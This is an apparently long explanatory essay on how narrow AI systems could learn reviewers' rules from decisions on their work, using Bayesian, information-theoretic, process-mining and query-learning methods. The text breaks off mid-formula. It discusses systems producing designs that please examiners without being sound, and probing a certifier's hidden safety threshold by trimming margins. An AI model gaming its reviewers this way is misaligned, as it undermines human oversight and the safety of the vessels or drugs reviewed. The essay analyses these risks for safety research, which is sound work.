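# How long-running AI systems can learn about institutions from decisions on their work

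## Why decisions on its work can teach a narrow system about institutions

A domain-restricted system is an AI system whose developers want it to know and work on only one technical field and deliberately withhold knowledge of people and institutions from it. An institution here is any organization, regulator or market whose rules and habits determine what happens to a piece of work. A system that designs bridges or drugs can do its calculations without information about planning offices or medicines agencies. Once it is in use, however, its designs go to these bodies and their decisions come back to it. For example, a planning office might approve one bridge and return another after six weeks. A system that keeps track of these results has evidence from which it could work out how the deciding body behaves, even if nobody told it that the body exists.

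### The case for leaving people out

The most direct argument for building such systems comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were writing about systems much more powerful than any that existed at the time. They asked safety researchers to put more effort into approaches that don't use "human models". By this they meant what a system learns about people's values from their approval, stated preferences or behaviour, as well as any attempt to imitate how people think.

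The main argument for keeping an AI system's knowledge narrow is that people can then check its work more reliably. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and the designs look good to the people who examine them. If the system knows about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has an accurate picture of what examiners like, it may have found a design that suits the examiners better than it suits the city. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the designs a system might produce are sound, and examiners pass 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. A design that passes is then sound with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system has learned enough about the examiners to get 60% of its unsound designs past them, their approval is weaker evidence even though they are as careful as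 before, and the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about manipulation, because a good psychological model helps a system find the mistakes people make and the loopholes they overlook. People still dispute how dangerous such knowledge is in practice. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a similar idea called a "behaviorist genie", an AI that is very good with material objects and technology but barred from modelling minds beyond a short list of permitted models. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also includes a similar proposal, "STEM AI", a system confined to science and engineering.

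Critics of the essay replied that a system loses too much usefulness if it is ignorant of people. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want halves the possible ways a system could behave, and it takes a great many such facts to single out the behaviour they want. The most useful systems will be those that gather the most of these facts and interpret them correctly, and a system that has them in detail understands people very well, whatever its developers intended. Without them, a system's usefulness will be limited. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded much of this. They wrote that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use, and they did not present their arguments as decisive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on Arbital's version that he thought the idea was too unlikely to become relevant to be worth attention while more urgent problems remained.

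The objection looks very hard to answer for a system that is supposed to run a city, but it is weaker for one that designs steel tanks. A customer can specify most of what matters about a tank as a volume, a pressure and a temperature. The system must learn the rest some other way if its designs are to succeed, and the obvious way is from people's decisions about those designs.

### A pressure-vessel designer

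Suppose a manufacturer uses a narrow AI system to design pressure vessels, the closed steel tanks that hold compressed air, steam or chemicals. Its developers trained it on mechanics, metallurgy and welding, but on nothing about the firm. For each job, the system receives a specification and produces drawings and calculations. These go to the company's review board and then to an outside certifier, whose stamp the firm needs before it can sell the vessel. Once both approve the design, the system orders plate, flanges and valves from suppliers.

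A submission is anything the system sends out for a decision, such as a design, an order, a bid or a request. Task feedback is whatever comes back about a submission, including the decision, its timing, any reasons, and later results such as a leak found in testing or a slump in sales. The decisions follow a decision rule, which maps features of a submission to approval, delay or refusal. Someone may have written the rule down, or it may exist only as habit.

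The wall of a thin-walled cylindrical vessel must be at least *t* = *pr*/*S* thick, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *S* the stress that the steel may safely carry. At a pressure of 2 megapascals, with a radius of 500 millimetres and an allowable stress of 138 megapascals, that gives about 7.2 millimetres. Suppose the board returns every version of this vessel with a wall under 9 millimetres and passes every thicker one. Perhaps a tank failed years ago, and the members have wanted about a quarter extra ever since. The 9-millimetre limit does not follow from the mechanics, so the system can learn about the reviewers as well as the vessel from these decisions, whereas a burst test would teach it only about the metal.

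A system that starts submitting 9-millimetre walls has therefore learned something about the board, but it need not store this in a form that refers to a board. It could instead lower its value for *S* from 138 to 111 megapascals, which produces the same walls. An engineer who inspected the system for knowledge of people would then find only a low value for the strength of plate. Kumar and Garrabrant listed a difficulty of this kind under "implicit human models", noting that even tasks that seem independent of people contain a little information about the motives behind them.

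### Why knowledge left out of training can come back

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed compressing a capable AI into the smallest program that can still learn (MDL stands for "minimum description length"), then using audited material to teach each copy of that program a single field. Drexler pointed out that reasoning alone can't supply some knowledge, such as vocabulary. Without specific information, a learner can't tell whether the dictionary it lacks is Chinese, English or Klingon. If developers leave such facts out and control what information the program receives afterwards, it won't learn them.

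The board's 9 millimetres is a fact of the same sort. The system could not deduce it in advance, however skilled it was in mechanics. But the protection lasts only as long as the control over inputs, and decisions on the system's work give it exactly the input it lacked. Drexler acknowledged that in some fields, tasks bring potentially significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the outside world. He added that this information need not accumulate, since developers can start each task from the same saved state.

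Drexler was less confident about inference. Developers who ration a system's knowledge have to judge what it could infer from the material they give it, as well as what the material states. The limits are clear in some areas, but for informal knowledge of the world, Drexler thought the extent of what a system could infer might be "extraordinarily hard to judge". His remark about outside information was about the tasks themselves, such as a request for a tank of a certain size. Decisions on the system's work probably carry more outside information, because the institution itself produces them and they continue for as long as the system is in use.

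Decisions on a system's work reflect an institution's unwritten rules as well as its written ones. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) cites an estimate that organizations have only 5–20% of their knowledge in documents. The figure is second-hand and at best a rough guess, but it is plausible that most knowledge goes unwritten, because people don't write down what doesn't seem worth the trouble. A developer could therefore remove every manual, regulation and organization chart from the training data without affecting most of an institution's working rules, which were never in those documents.

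Whether any of this builds up depends on what the system carries from one task to the next. A stateless system starts every task afresh, so a refusal on Monday doesn't affect what it submits on Tuesday. A stateful system carries something over, mainly through persistent memory or weight updates. Persistent memory is information stored outside the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and available in later tasks, such as a text file of past refusals. Weight updates change the numbers themselves. The difference matters to anyone who wants to see or undo what the system has learned, because people can correct a single memory entry without retraining the model. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) describes this as an advantage of explicit knowledge over knowledge held in weights. If the manufacturer runs forty instances, or running copies, of a system with a common memory, a refusal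 that one of them receives is available to the other thirty-nine.

Improvement from experience after deployment is generally called continual learning. The European Union's AI Act already allows for it, defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) examines the passage containing this definition to determine where the Act's threshold for inference lies.

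Nobody appears to have put a domain-restricted system before a real review board and measured what it inferred. The nearest laboratory evidence concerns general-purpose models. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the names of fictitious chatbots and descriptions of their behaviour, but not on example conversations with them. They then gave the model sample responses typical of one chatbot, and it correctly inferred the name for at least one of the chatbots. So a model can combine behaviour it observes with facts from earlier training to infer an explanation that nobody stated. This evidence falls short of the pressure-vessel case because the experimenters had supplied the descriptions, whereas a domain-restricted system has no description of a review board to match the decisions against.

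Continual learning also undermines part of the argument for restriction. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that leaving out human models does not entirely remove the checking problem. If developers repeatedly examine a system's designs, reject the odd ones and adjust the system, the designs drift towards ones that get past the developers. Kumar and Garrabrant considered this pressure weaker and less worrying than the pressure inside a system that models people as it works, partly because it operates less often. That holds while the developers make the adjustments. When the system adjusts itself after each refusal, the pressure acts inside the system and on every submission. They also advised developers to decide early whether to model humans, and to do it either very well or not at all. A system that learns about the board from refusals ends up in between, with a partial human model that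 nobody planned or checked.

Arbital's list of requirements for a behaviorist genie suggests that it would be hard for developers to block the modelling when it starts. The list includes a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model a human or anything that humans partly affect. Approval dates, order books and the wall thickness of tanks would all count.

### Four levels of institutional knowledge

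A system that adds a quarter to its wall thickness still knows very little about the board. It helps to separate four levels:

1. Outcomes: which submissions pass.
2. Procedure: what steps a submission goes through, and what delays it meets.
3. Priorities: who decides, and what they care about.
4. Influence: what would change their decisions.

Learning to predict outcomes takes the least evidence. The system needs only designs paired with decisions, and it can use any pattern that fits them, even one that has the cause wrong (as with the pessimistic figure for steel). If the board's threshold is between 7 and 11 millimetres and the members apply it consistently, four well-chosen submissions, each halving the range, locate it to within a quarter of a millimetre. The choice of submissions matters as much as their number, since twenty designs that were all 12 millimetres thick would pass and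 leave the threshold as uncertain as before.

To learn procedure, the system needs dates as well as verdicts, and it needs cases that took different routes. Suppose vessels regularly take 30 days from submission to stamp. The board may take 10 of those days and the certifier 20, or the reverse, and more vessels with the same total would not show which. A minor revision that only the board has to see, and that comes back in 10 days, would suggest that the board takes 10 days and the certifier 20. A holiday or a backlog can also cause delay, so the system needs several such cases before it can treat the interval as a regular step.

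A board's priorities are harder to learn because different motives can produce identical decisions. Say the board refuses three vessels made from a new supplier's plate. The members may distrust the supplier's paperwork, or they may be protecting an old business relationship. Both explanations fit the verdicts and the dates equally well. The two motives would lead to different decisions only on a vessel the system has not yet submitted, one with the new supplier's plate and a full set of test certificates. To learn what a board cares about, a system needs cases that distinguish between possible motives, and ordinary work may supply few of them. A signature on a refusal identifies the signer at once, but learning the signer's concerns may take dozens of decisions, and the board's membership may change in that time.

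To learn what influences decisions, a system needs evidence that even a long record of past decisions may not contain. Suppose designs with long stress reports pass more often than designs with short ones. Long reports may persuade the reviewers, or the system may write them mainly for familiar vessels, which would have passed anyway. To find out, the system would have to submit closely similar designs with and without the long report, or wait until such a comparison arose by chance. Even a correct answer can go out of date, because reviewers who notice that reports are getting longer may start to read them differently.

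All this assumes that the system sees only verdicts, without reasons, and starts with no background knowledge. Written reasons make learning faster at every level, provided they are the institution's real reasons. Background knowledge also helps. A general-purpose language model was trained on many accounts of boards, inspectors and purchasing departments, so one refusal letter may be enough for it to make a fair guess at the priorities behind the refusal. A domain-restricted system lacks this knowledge and has to infer the priorities from the decisions themselves, which arrive only as often as the board meets.

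## What an approval, a refusal or a delay reveals

If a review board meets once a month, a system that submits designs to it may get a dozen decisions a year, so it matters how much the system can learn from each one. For simple decision rules, probability theory gives a fairly exact answer. The amount depends heavily on which designs the system submits and what the board sends back with its verdict.

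### Updating on a refusal

Suppose the pressure-vessel designer has begun to specify a new alloy, and the certifier may have a policy of refusing it. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each decision should change the system's belief in such a policy. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the decision = odds before the decision × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the decision if the policy exists, divided by its probability if the policy does not. Say the system starts with a probability of 0.1 that the policy exists, which is odds of 1 to 9. The certifier refuses 90% of designs in the alloy if the policy exists, and 20% for other reasons if it does not. Each refusal then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The probability rises from 0.1 to 0.33 after one refusal, to 0.69 after two and to about 0.91 after three.

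An approval would be stronger evidence than a refusal here. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, so a single approval after the three refusals would lower the probability to 0.56. The certifier could refuse a design for many reasons, but it would be unlikely to approve one if it had a policy against the alloy.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each refusal is separate evidence. If all three designs had the same awkward weld, and the certifier was certain to treat them alike, the three refusals count as one and the probability should stay at 0.33. A system that keeps sending near copies of one design can therefore become very sure of something false. The system could also run the same calculation without any concept of a certifier, using the hypothesis "designs in this alloy are sent back".

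### How much one verdict can carry

The entropy of a decision is the average amount of information in it, measured in bits. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. If a submission passes with probability *p*, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This comes to 1 bit when approval and refusal are equally likely, and to about 0.47 bits when nine submissions in ten pass. In the nine-in-ten case a refusal carries 3.3 bits, but it comes only once in ten submissions, and each approval carries just 0.15. (A price or a sales figure can carry more than one bit, since it can take many values.)

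The entropy of a verdict differs a good deal between institutions. *New drug submissions in Canada* reports that Health Canada considered 272 new drug substances between December 2015 and the end of 2022 and approved 257, which gives an entropy of about 0.31 bits per verdict. In the United States, the consultancy Avalere Health estimates that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent refusal letters for 37% of drugs and biologics in the 2018–2022 funding cycle, according to RAPS's *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*. That gives about 0.95 bits, three times as much. The comparison is rough, because the FDA later approves many of the drugs it first refuses.

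A decision's entropy is also only an upper limit on what a system learns from it about any particular rule. The certifier's first decision on the new alloy has an entropy of 0.84 bits, but only about 0.14 bits concern the alloy policy. The rest reflects the other reasons a certifier might refuse a design.

### Searching for a hidden threshold

Suppose the certifier requires a minimum safety margin that is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 1 to 100. Identifying one of 100 possibilities takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, so a system needs at least seven yes-or-no decisions to be sure of finding the minimum. Seven are enough if each submission splits the remaining range roughly in half. If the minimum is 37%, the system submits designs with margins of 50% (passed), 25% (refused), 38% (passed), 32% (refused), 35% (refused), 37% (passed) and 36% (refused), which leaves 37% as the only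 possibility.

Four of those seven designs were refused, and few firms would put up with that. If the system has to keep 90% of its submissions approved, each decision gives it at most 0.47 bits of information on average. It then needs an average of at least 14.2 submissions (6.64/0.469), however cleverly it chooses them. The halving method would need 40 submissions to keep its four refusals within a tenth of the total, and 33 of the 40 would be safe designs that taught the system nothing. It would do better to test only about the top tenth of the remaining range each time, because most of those tests would pass.

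Many systems can't choose what to submit at all, since customers' jobs determine the designs. A standard result in learning theory covers this case. Let |*H*| be the number of rules the system considers possible, *ε* the error rate it will tolerate and *δ* the acceptable chance of missing that target. If submissions are independent, the certifier is consistent and the true rule is among those considered, it is enough to see

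*n* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*))

decisions and adopt any rule that fits them all. The proof is short. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction *ε* of designs has a chance below (1 − *ε*)ⁿ of fitting *n* random decisions. With |*H*| rules in play, the chance that any such bad rule survives is below |*H*|(1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which is at most |*H*|e^(−*εn*). Setting that equal to *δ* and solving for *n* gives the formula. With 100 rules and both *ε* and *δ* at 0.05, it comes to 20 × (4.61 + 3.00), or just over 152. After 153 decisions, the system can therefore be 95% confident that its rule is right on at least 95% of designs like those it has been sending.

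That figure is cautious because the formula has to work for any 100 rules, however odd. A system that knows it is looking for a threshold can take the lowest margin approved so far as the minimum. By a similar argument, it then needs only 59 decisions, the point at which 0.95ⁿ falls to 0.05. That is still more than eight times the number of chosen submissions, and it gives 95% accuracy on ordinary work instead of the exact minimum.

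Being able to choose what to submit matters so much because a system can already predict the decision on most submissions it doesn't choose. When the remaining candidates run from 33% to 38%, only a design with a margin between 33% and 37% can separate them. If a system's designs have margins spread evenly from 1% to 100%, only one in 20 will fall in that range on average, and fewer will be useful as the candidates narrow. To double its precision, a system that can choose its submissions needs one more decision, while a system that can't needs roughly as many more as it has already had.

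Most engineering work probably falls between the two. The customer fixes the pressure and the diameter, but the designer has some freedom over the margin. A system that removes a little steel from each successive design to save money, and puts some back after a refusal, is searching for the certifier's threshold even if it doesn't intend to study the certifier. Instances that share their results could divide this search among themselves.

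Reviewers are also less consistent than the example assumes. If the certifier gives the wrong answer at random one time in ten, a decision carries at most 0.53 bits about the threshold, and even a system with complete freedom needs at least 12.5 submissions on average. A threshold is also about as simple as a rule can be. If approval could depend in any way on ten yes-or-no features of a design, the system would have to see a decision on each of the 1,024 possible combinations. It can learn the rule from fewer decisions only if the rule is simpler and the system looks for simple rules first.

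### What timing adds

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing office approves every order for steel plate. The verdicts then have zero entropy, so a system that recorded only verdicts would learn nothing. But if orders below about €10,000 clear in two days and larger ones take nine, the dates reveal a threshold, probably a signature limit above which a more senior manager has to sign. If the limit could be any of 100 equally likely sums, seven well-chosen orders would be enough to find it, and the office would approve all seven. So the need to keep 90% of submissions approved, which doubled the effort of finding the certifier's margin, doesn't slow a system that learns from dates.

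The dates show where the sum lies, but not that a signature causes the wait. Large orders might need a credit check instead, and separating such possibilities is part of reconstructing the whole procedure. A more ordinary explanation is a queue. If the firm places its large orders at the end of each quarter, when every other department is ordering too, the office may just take nine days to get to them. The system could check by sending a small order and a large one on the same day, since a shared queue would delay both.

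*The Queue Inference Engine* (Larson, 1990) proposes a way to reconstruct an unrecorded queue using only the times at which each customer's service began and ended, assuming that customers arrive at random and independently of one another (a Poisson process). An earlier version, *Deducing Queue Statistics from Transactional Data* (1988), lists the main results for each busy period: the average wait, the average number of customers waiting, and the likely length of the queue that a random arrival would meet.

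A small case shows how waiting times can be estimated even when nobody recorded when the work arrived. A clerk with an empty desk starts file A when it arrives and finishes it at the end of day one. The clerk then goes straight on to file B, which takes until the end of day two, and straight on to file C, with nothing to do after that. File B must have arrived during day one, because it was ready when the clerk finished A. File C must have arrived after B and before the end of day two. If files come in at random, all pairs of arrival times within those limits are equally likely. In a third of them, C also arrived on day one, so B and C were waiting together. The average wait is 0.56 days for B and 0.78 days for C. For an office that serves people in order of arrival, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add each customer's probable delay to the list of results.

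An applicant is usually in the opposite position to Larson's observer. It knows when it sent its files and when they came back, but not when the clerk picked them up or what other work the clerk had, so it can't apply Larson's method to its own dates alone. It also can't separate waiting time from handling time unless the institution publishes its log or the applicant compares submissions from the same day.

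Delays can vary widely even when the cause is known. *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* examined 30 applications that the European Food Safety Authority rejected for the same breach, a failure to give prior notice of studies. The rejections took 297 days on average and ranged from 74 to 570 days. The authority rejected 28 of the 30 at the intake stage, before any scientific evaluation had begun, so an applicant who took a long wait as a sign of disagreement among the scientists would probably have been wrong. The average also fell from 334 days for applications submitted in 2021 to 214 for those submitted in 2023, so a system that based its estimates on the older cases would have expected too long a wait for the newer ones.

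A quick refusal can be just as misleading, because it can look like a paperwork problem when it is usually about the science. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether a new drug application is complete enough to review, and the grounds for refusal include a missing form or English translation. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 of these early refusals and found that 544 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave, or 84.5%, were scientific deficiencies.

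Sometimes the applicant causes the delay. In 2026 the FDA moved its decision on deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, from 22 August to 22 November. Asianet Newsable's *SMMT Stock Plunges Overnight On FDA Rejection* explains that the manufacturer, Capricor, had submitted two-year follow-up data and the agency wanted time to assess it. The extra three months were a sign of neither interest nor doubt, though someone who saw only the dates might have taken them for either. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reports that the FDA refused the therapy for a second time that November.

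### What stated reasons add

If the certifier wrote "the minimum margin is 37%", the system would get all 6.64 bits from that one sentence, without needing the seven chosen submissions or the 153 unchosen ones. Reasons can also settle questions that no number of verdicts would, such as whether a board distrusts a supplier's paperwork or the supplier itself. The FDA's refusal letters are a good real example, because the agency has to explain its refusals in detail and has published several hundred of the letters.

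Before 2008, the FDA sent unsuccessful applicants either an "approvable" or a "not approvable" letter. *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (Federal Register, 2008) replaced both with the "complete response letter" still in use. Investors had been using "not approvable" letters to judge a drug's prospects. According to Romza-Kutz and Roth, of the law firm Husch Blackwell, the new letters were meant to describe an application's faults more fully without hinting at whether the FDA would eventually approve it.

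The regulations require the letter to describe every specific deficiency the FDA has identified and, where possible, to recommend fixes. But if the data are plainly inadequate, the FDA may refuse the application before inspecting the factory or reviewing the label. An applicant who fixes everything on the list may therefore get a second refusal on new grounds, even though the agency's rule hasn't changed. The letters also give a skewed picture of what reviewers care about, because the regulations direct reviewers to report easily corrected faults during the review, and applicants can fix many of those before any letter goes out.

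For a long time, usually only the applicant saw the FDA's letter refusing a drug. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, and its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said that drug developers had been "playing a guessing game". That September the FDA added 89 more and promised to release new letters promptly, with trade secrets and confidential commercial information removed. A company, or an AI system working for one, can now learn from other companies' refusals without submitting anything itself. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* quotes a drugmaker's objection that one letter "provided a roadmap to competitors on how to achieve FDA approval". The drugmaker had an interest in making the disclosure sound damaging, but its complaint is plausible.

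The FDA has not released letters consistently. It stopped in April 2026 after that drugmaker's petition (Life Science Leader, *An Incomplete Response*), then posted 14 new ones in July (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported what looked like another pause, but the agency published a prominent letter within a week.

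A system that sees only the verdict on its work could badly misjudge what to fix. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that more than half of the published FDA rejection letters cited concerns about manufacturing, while 27% noted a need for more data, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. In autumn 2025 the FDA refused a new syringe for Regeneron's eye drug Eylea and a muscle-disease therapy from Scholar Rock. The products had little in common except a plant in Indiana, run by Novo Nordisk, where inspectors had found contamination. A system that had designed one of these products and saw only the refusal might well have changed the product. With the letter, it would have known to look for another factory, which Regeneron found.

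### Where reasons mislead

To learn which features lead to refusal, a system has to compare how common they are among refused and approved applications, so counting the reasons in refusal letters isn't enough. If 60% of refused applications and 60% of approved ones had a certain weakness, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weakness is no evidence that an application will be refused. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, a study of European medicines applications from 2021 to 2025, acknowledges this problem because its data contain only refused and withdrawn applications. It also warns that the public reports it relied on are a "redacted and edited version" of the committee's deliberations.

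What a system learns also depends on which letters are available. The FDA's first batch covered only drugs that it later approved, so companies had overcome every fault the letters described. A system trained on that batch alone would probably conclude that almost any refusal can be put right. In Canada, many submissions fail without being refused. Companies withdrew 11 submissions after Health Canada had found deficiencies that would have ruled out approval, and the agency generally published few or no details about those deficiencies. A record that listed only approvals and refusals would miss those cases.

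Second-hand accounts of a refusal are even worse. RAPS's *FDA researchers make case for more transparency* reports that FDA researchers compared refusal letters with the press releases companies issued about them, and found that the releases matched only 93 of the agency's 687 statements, or 14%. Press releases are short and can't be expected to cover everything, but a system that learned about the FDA from them would see only a small sample of the agency's reasons, and probably one that flatters the companies.

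In November 2026 the FDA refused ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug. In its announcement, the developer, Summit Therapeutics, said the agency had found no statistically significant improvement in overall survival (how long patients live). Summit added that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one. A system that learned from this explanation would probably infer that the FDA requires a survival benefit in this disease.

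The FDA published its letter two days later, and it points to a different rule. According to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety*, reviewers also objected that 93% of the events in the analysis of progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) came from patients enrolled in China. They had warned the company about this in March 2023 and again in May 2025. They recommended a new trial across several regions and would accept a clear improvement in overall survival, progression-free survival or another measure of clinical benefit. Improving overall survival was therefore one of several ways to succeed, and the choice of patients, which the inferred rule leaves out, was a serious obstacle.

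Even a first-hand reason may not be the real one. A board that distrusts a supplier might write that the stress report is incomplete, because that is easier to defend. The system can test a stated reason by fixing the fault and submitting the design again. Suppose the system gives the board's explanation a probability of 0.8, and expects the corrected design to pass with probability 0.9 if the explanation is real and 0.3 if it isn't. A second refusal multiplies the odds that the explanation is real by 0.1/0.7, which lowers its probability to about 0.36.

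Such tests can be slow. The FDA takes two or six months to review a resubmitted drug application, depending on how it classifies the resubmission. The results are also hard to interpret when the first list of faults may have been incomplete. If reviewers find new problems so often that a corrected design has only a 50% chance of passing even when the original reason for refusal was real, a second refusal lowers the probability that it was real only from 0.8 to 0.74.

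## Reconstructing rules, procedures and priorities from a record of decisions

A system can find a single number, such as a minimum safety margin, by narrowing a range. But a review also has steps in some order, and reviewers weigh considerations against each other. Computer scientists and economists have developed methods for recovering the order and the weights from records, some of them decades old. A language-model agent can also write rules in ordinary words after each decision, but the older methods are easier to examine because researchers know what each one needs and when it fails.

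### Recovering a procedure from a log

Process mining reconstructs procedures from event logs. Each entry in a log names a case, a step and the step's place in the order. Suppose the manufacturer's tracking system shows the pressure-vessel designer these five histories:

| Vessel | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | receipt, stress check, weld check, vote, stamp |
| 2 | receipt, weld check, stress check, vote, stamp |
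| 3 | receipt, stress check, weld check, vote, return |
| 4 | receipt, weld check, stress check, vote, return |
| 5 | receipt, short review, vote, stamp |

The alpha algorithm, developed by the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst and colleagues, can turn this log into a model of the review. *Discovering Petri Nets From Event Logs*, by van der Aalst and van Dongen, describes how it works. The algorithm first lists every pair of steps in which one came directly after the other. If the vote sometimes comes directly after the weld check and never directly before it, the algorithm assumes that the check leads to the vote. If two steps occur in both orders, like the stress check and the weld check, it assumes that they can run in parallel. If neither step ever comes directly after the other, as with the short review and the stress check, they may be alternatives.

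The algorithm then looks for two groups of steps such that everything in one group leads to everything in the other, and no steps within a group ever directly follow each other. It keeps only the largest such pairs of groups. The vessel log gives five:

- receipt leads to the stress check or the short review
- receipt leads to the weld check or the short review
- the stress check or the short review leads to the vote
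- the weld check or the short review leads to the vote
- the vote leads to a stamp or a return

Each line becomes a "place" in a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark how far a case has progressed. A step can happen only when every place before it holds a token. It uses up those tokens and puts one in every place after it. Receipt of a vessel puts a token in each of the two places that follow it. The short review takes both tokens, while the stress check and the weld check take one each, so a vessel gets either the short review or both checks. The vote can't happen until the short review or both checks are finished.

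The algorithm extracts a fair amount from five lines, with no prior information about the organization. A system with no knowledge of review boards would produce the same diagram, even if the steps had labels like "status 3".

The diagram allows six histories, but the log contains only five. In the sixth, the board returns a vessel after a short review. This may be possible but not have happened yet, or the board may give short reviews only to repeat orders, which it always passes. The alpha algorithm can't represent the second case. Even if the log had a hundred short reviews and every one ended in a stamp, the diagram would be the same, because the algorithm uses only the order of neighbouring steps and ignores how often anything happens. Van der Aalst and van Dongen call a link between steps that aren't neighbours a non-local dependency. In their example, 45 cases take one path and 42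 take another, and the two paths share a middle step. The model allows cases to switch paths at that step, though none did.

Ignoring frequency also makes the algorithm fragile. If a clerk mistakenly enters one vote before the weld check, the algorithm treats the two steps as able to run in parallel, even if a thousand other entries have the correct order. The basic algorithm also mishandles short loops. If a certifier asks for clarification once on some designs, twice on others and never on the rest, it produces a model in which every design needs exactly one clarification.

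A log can also be too short. If it covered only vessels 1, 3 and 5, the system would wrongly conclude that the weld check always follows the stress check. Working from pairs of neighbouring steps reduces how much the log must cover. Ten steps that can run in any order have 3,628,800 possible sequences, and no office will ever produce them all, but van der Aalst and van Dongen point out that the alpha algorithm needs only 90 ordered pairs.

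Later methods deal with many of these failures. *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (Küsters and van der Aalst, 2023) presents Alpha+++, a version that overcomes many of the original's limitations and was tested on several public logs from real organizations. Other difficulties come from the data. Event logs provide only positive examples, as van der Aalst notes in *Discovering Directly-Follows Complete Petri Nets From Event Data*. They record what happened, so a step that never occurred may be forbidden or merely rare. A diagram that allowed any step at any time would fit every log perfectly and predict nothing, so a good method has to exclude some steps without proof that they are impossible.

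If a log also has dates and names, the same techniques can locate bottlenecks and show who works with whom. To study why some designs are stamped and others returned after the vote, the system can separately compare the features of the two groups. But an outside applicant rarely sees a log this detailed. If the manufacturer's tracking system reported only receipt and result, each of the five histories would contain just two steps, and no algorithm could infer the checks between them from the order of the steps.

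### Learning a procedure by asking questions

A system that can choose its submissions may learn more than one that relies on a log of whatever work happened to come in. The L* algorithm, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin published in 1987, extends this approach from learning a threshold to learning a whole procedure. It can learn any procedure that a finite-state machine can represent. In such a procedure, a file is always in one of a fixed number of situations, and each event moves it to another or leaves it where it is.

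University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes a learner that knows every possible kind of event in advance and a teacher that answers its questions. The learner can ask whether a particular sequence of events ends in acceptance (a membership query) or whether a proposed machine is correct (an equivalence query). If the machine is incorrect, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which Angluin defines as a sequence that the proposed machine and the correct one classify differently.

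Suppose a certifier accepts a file only if it has at least two test reports dated after the last design change. The learner knows that it can add a report or change the design, and nothing else. It proceeds as follows:

1. It asks about an empty file, a file with one report and a file with one change. The certifier would refuse all three, so the learner proposes a machine that refuses everything.
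2. The teacher says that this is wrong and gives a counterexample: a file with two reports passes.
3. The learner compares the empty file with the one-report file. The certifier refuses both, but one more report would get the second file accepted and not the first. They must be different situations.
4. It applies the same two tests (does the file pass now, and would it pass with one more report?) to the other short sequences. Every file behaves like one with no reports, one report or two, and any design change sends it back to the start.
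5. It proposes a machine with those three situations, and the teacher confirms it.

This takes eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, the number of queries L* needs grows only polynomially with the number of situations and the length of the counterexamples, so it is practical for much larger machines.

The equivalence queries are essential. The Warsaw notes explain that membership queries alone can never identify the procedure, because infinitely many procedures agree with any finite set of answers. For example, a certifier who also blocked every file after its twentieth change would have given the same eleven answers, since none of the files had more than one change.

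No planning office will check an applicant's theory of its procedure and give a counterexample if it is wrong. The usual substitute is to predict decisions on ordinary work until a prediction fails. As with the certifier's safety margin, 59 correct independent predictions in a row would give the system 95% confidence that its predictions are at least 95% accurate. The system could still easily miss the twentieth-change rule.

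Even the membership queries depend on strong assumptions. The certifier must treat each query as a fresh file unconnected with the others, but real officials remember applicants. The certifier must also give the same answer to the same question every time. If each answer took a month, the eleven queries would take most of a year, and some would involve files that no sensible firm would send. The learner also has to know the full list of events beforehand. A phone call from an impatient customer might move a file along, but a domain-restricted system would have no reason to include phone calls in its list.

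L* suits an automated purchasing portal much better than a review board, because a portal that checks order forms against fixed rules responds immediately and consistently and lets the user start again.

### Estimating what an agency weighs

A model of the procedure shows that the board votes after the checks, but it doesn't show what the members care about. The economist Daniel McFadden developed a way to estimate this for a public agency. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975) sets out the theory, and a companion paper of the same title (1976) applies it to the California Division of Highways' choice of freeway routes.

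The input is a set of past choices. For each one, the analyst needs the options the agency considered, their measurable features, and the option it picked. The method gives each option *i* a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

*V*ᵢ = *β*₁*x*₁ᵢ + *β*₂*x*₂ᵢ + …

In the logit model, the probability that the agency chooses option *i* is then

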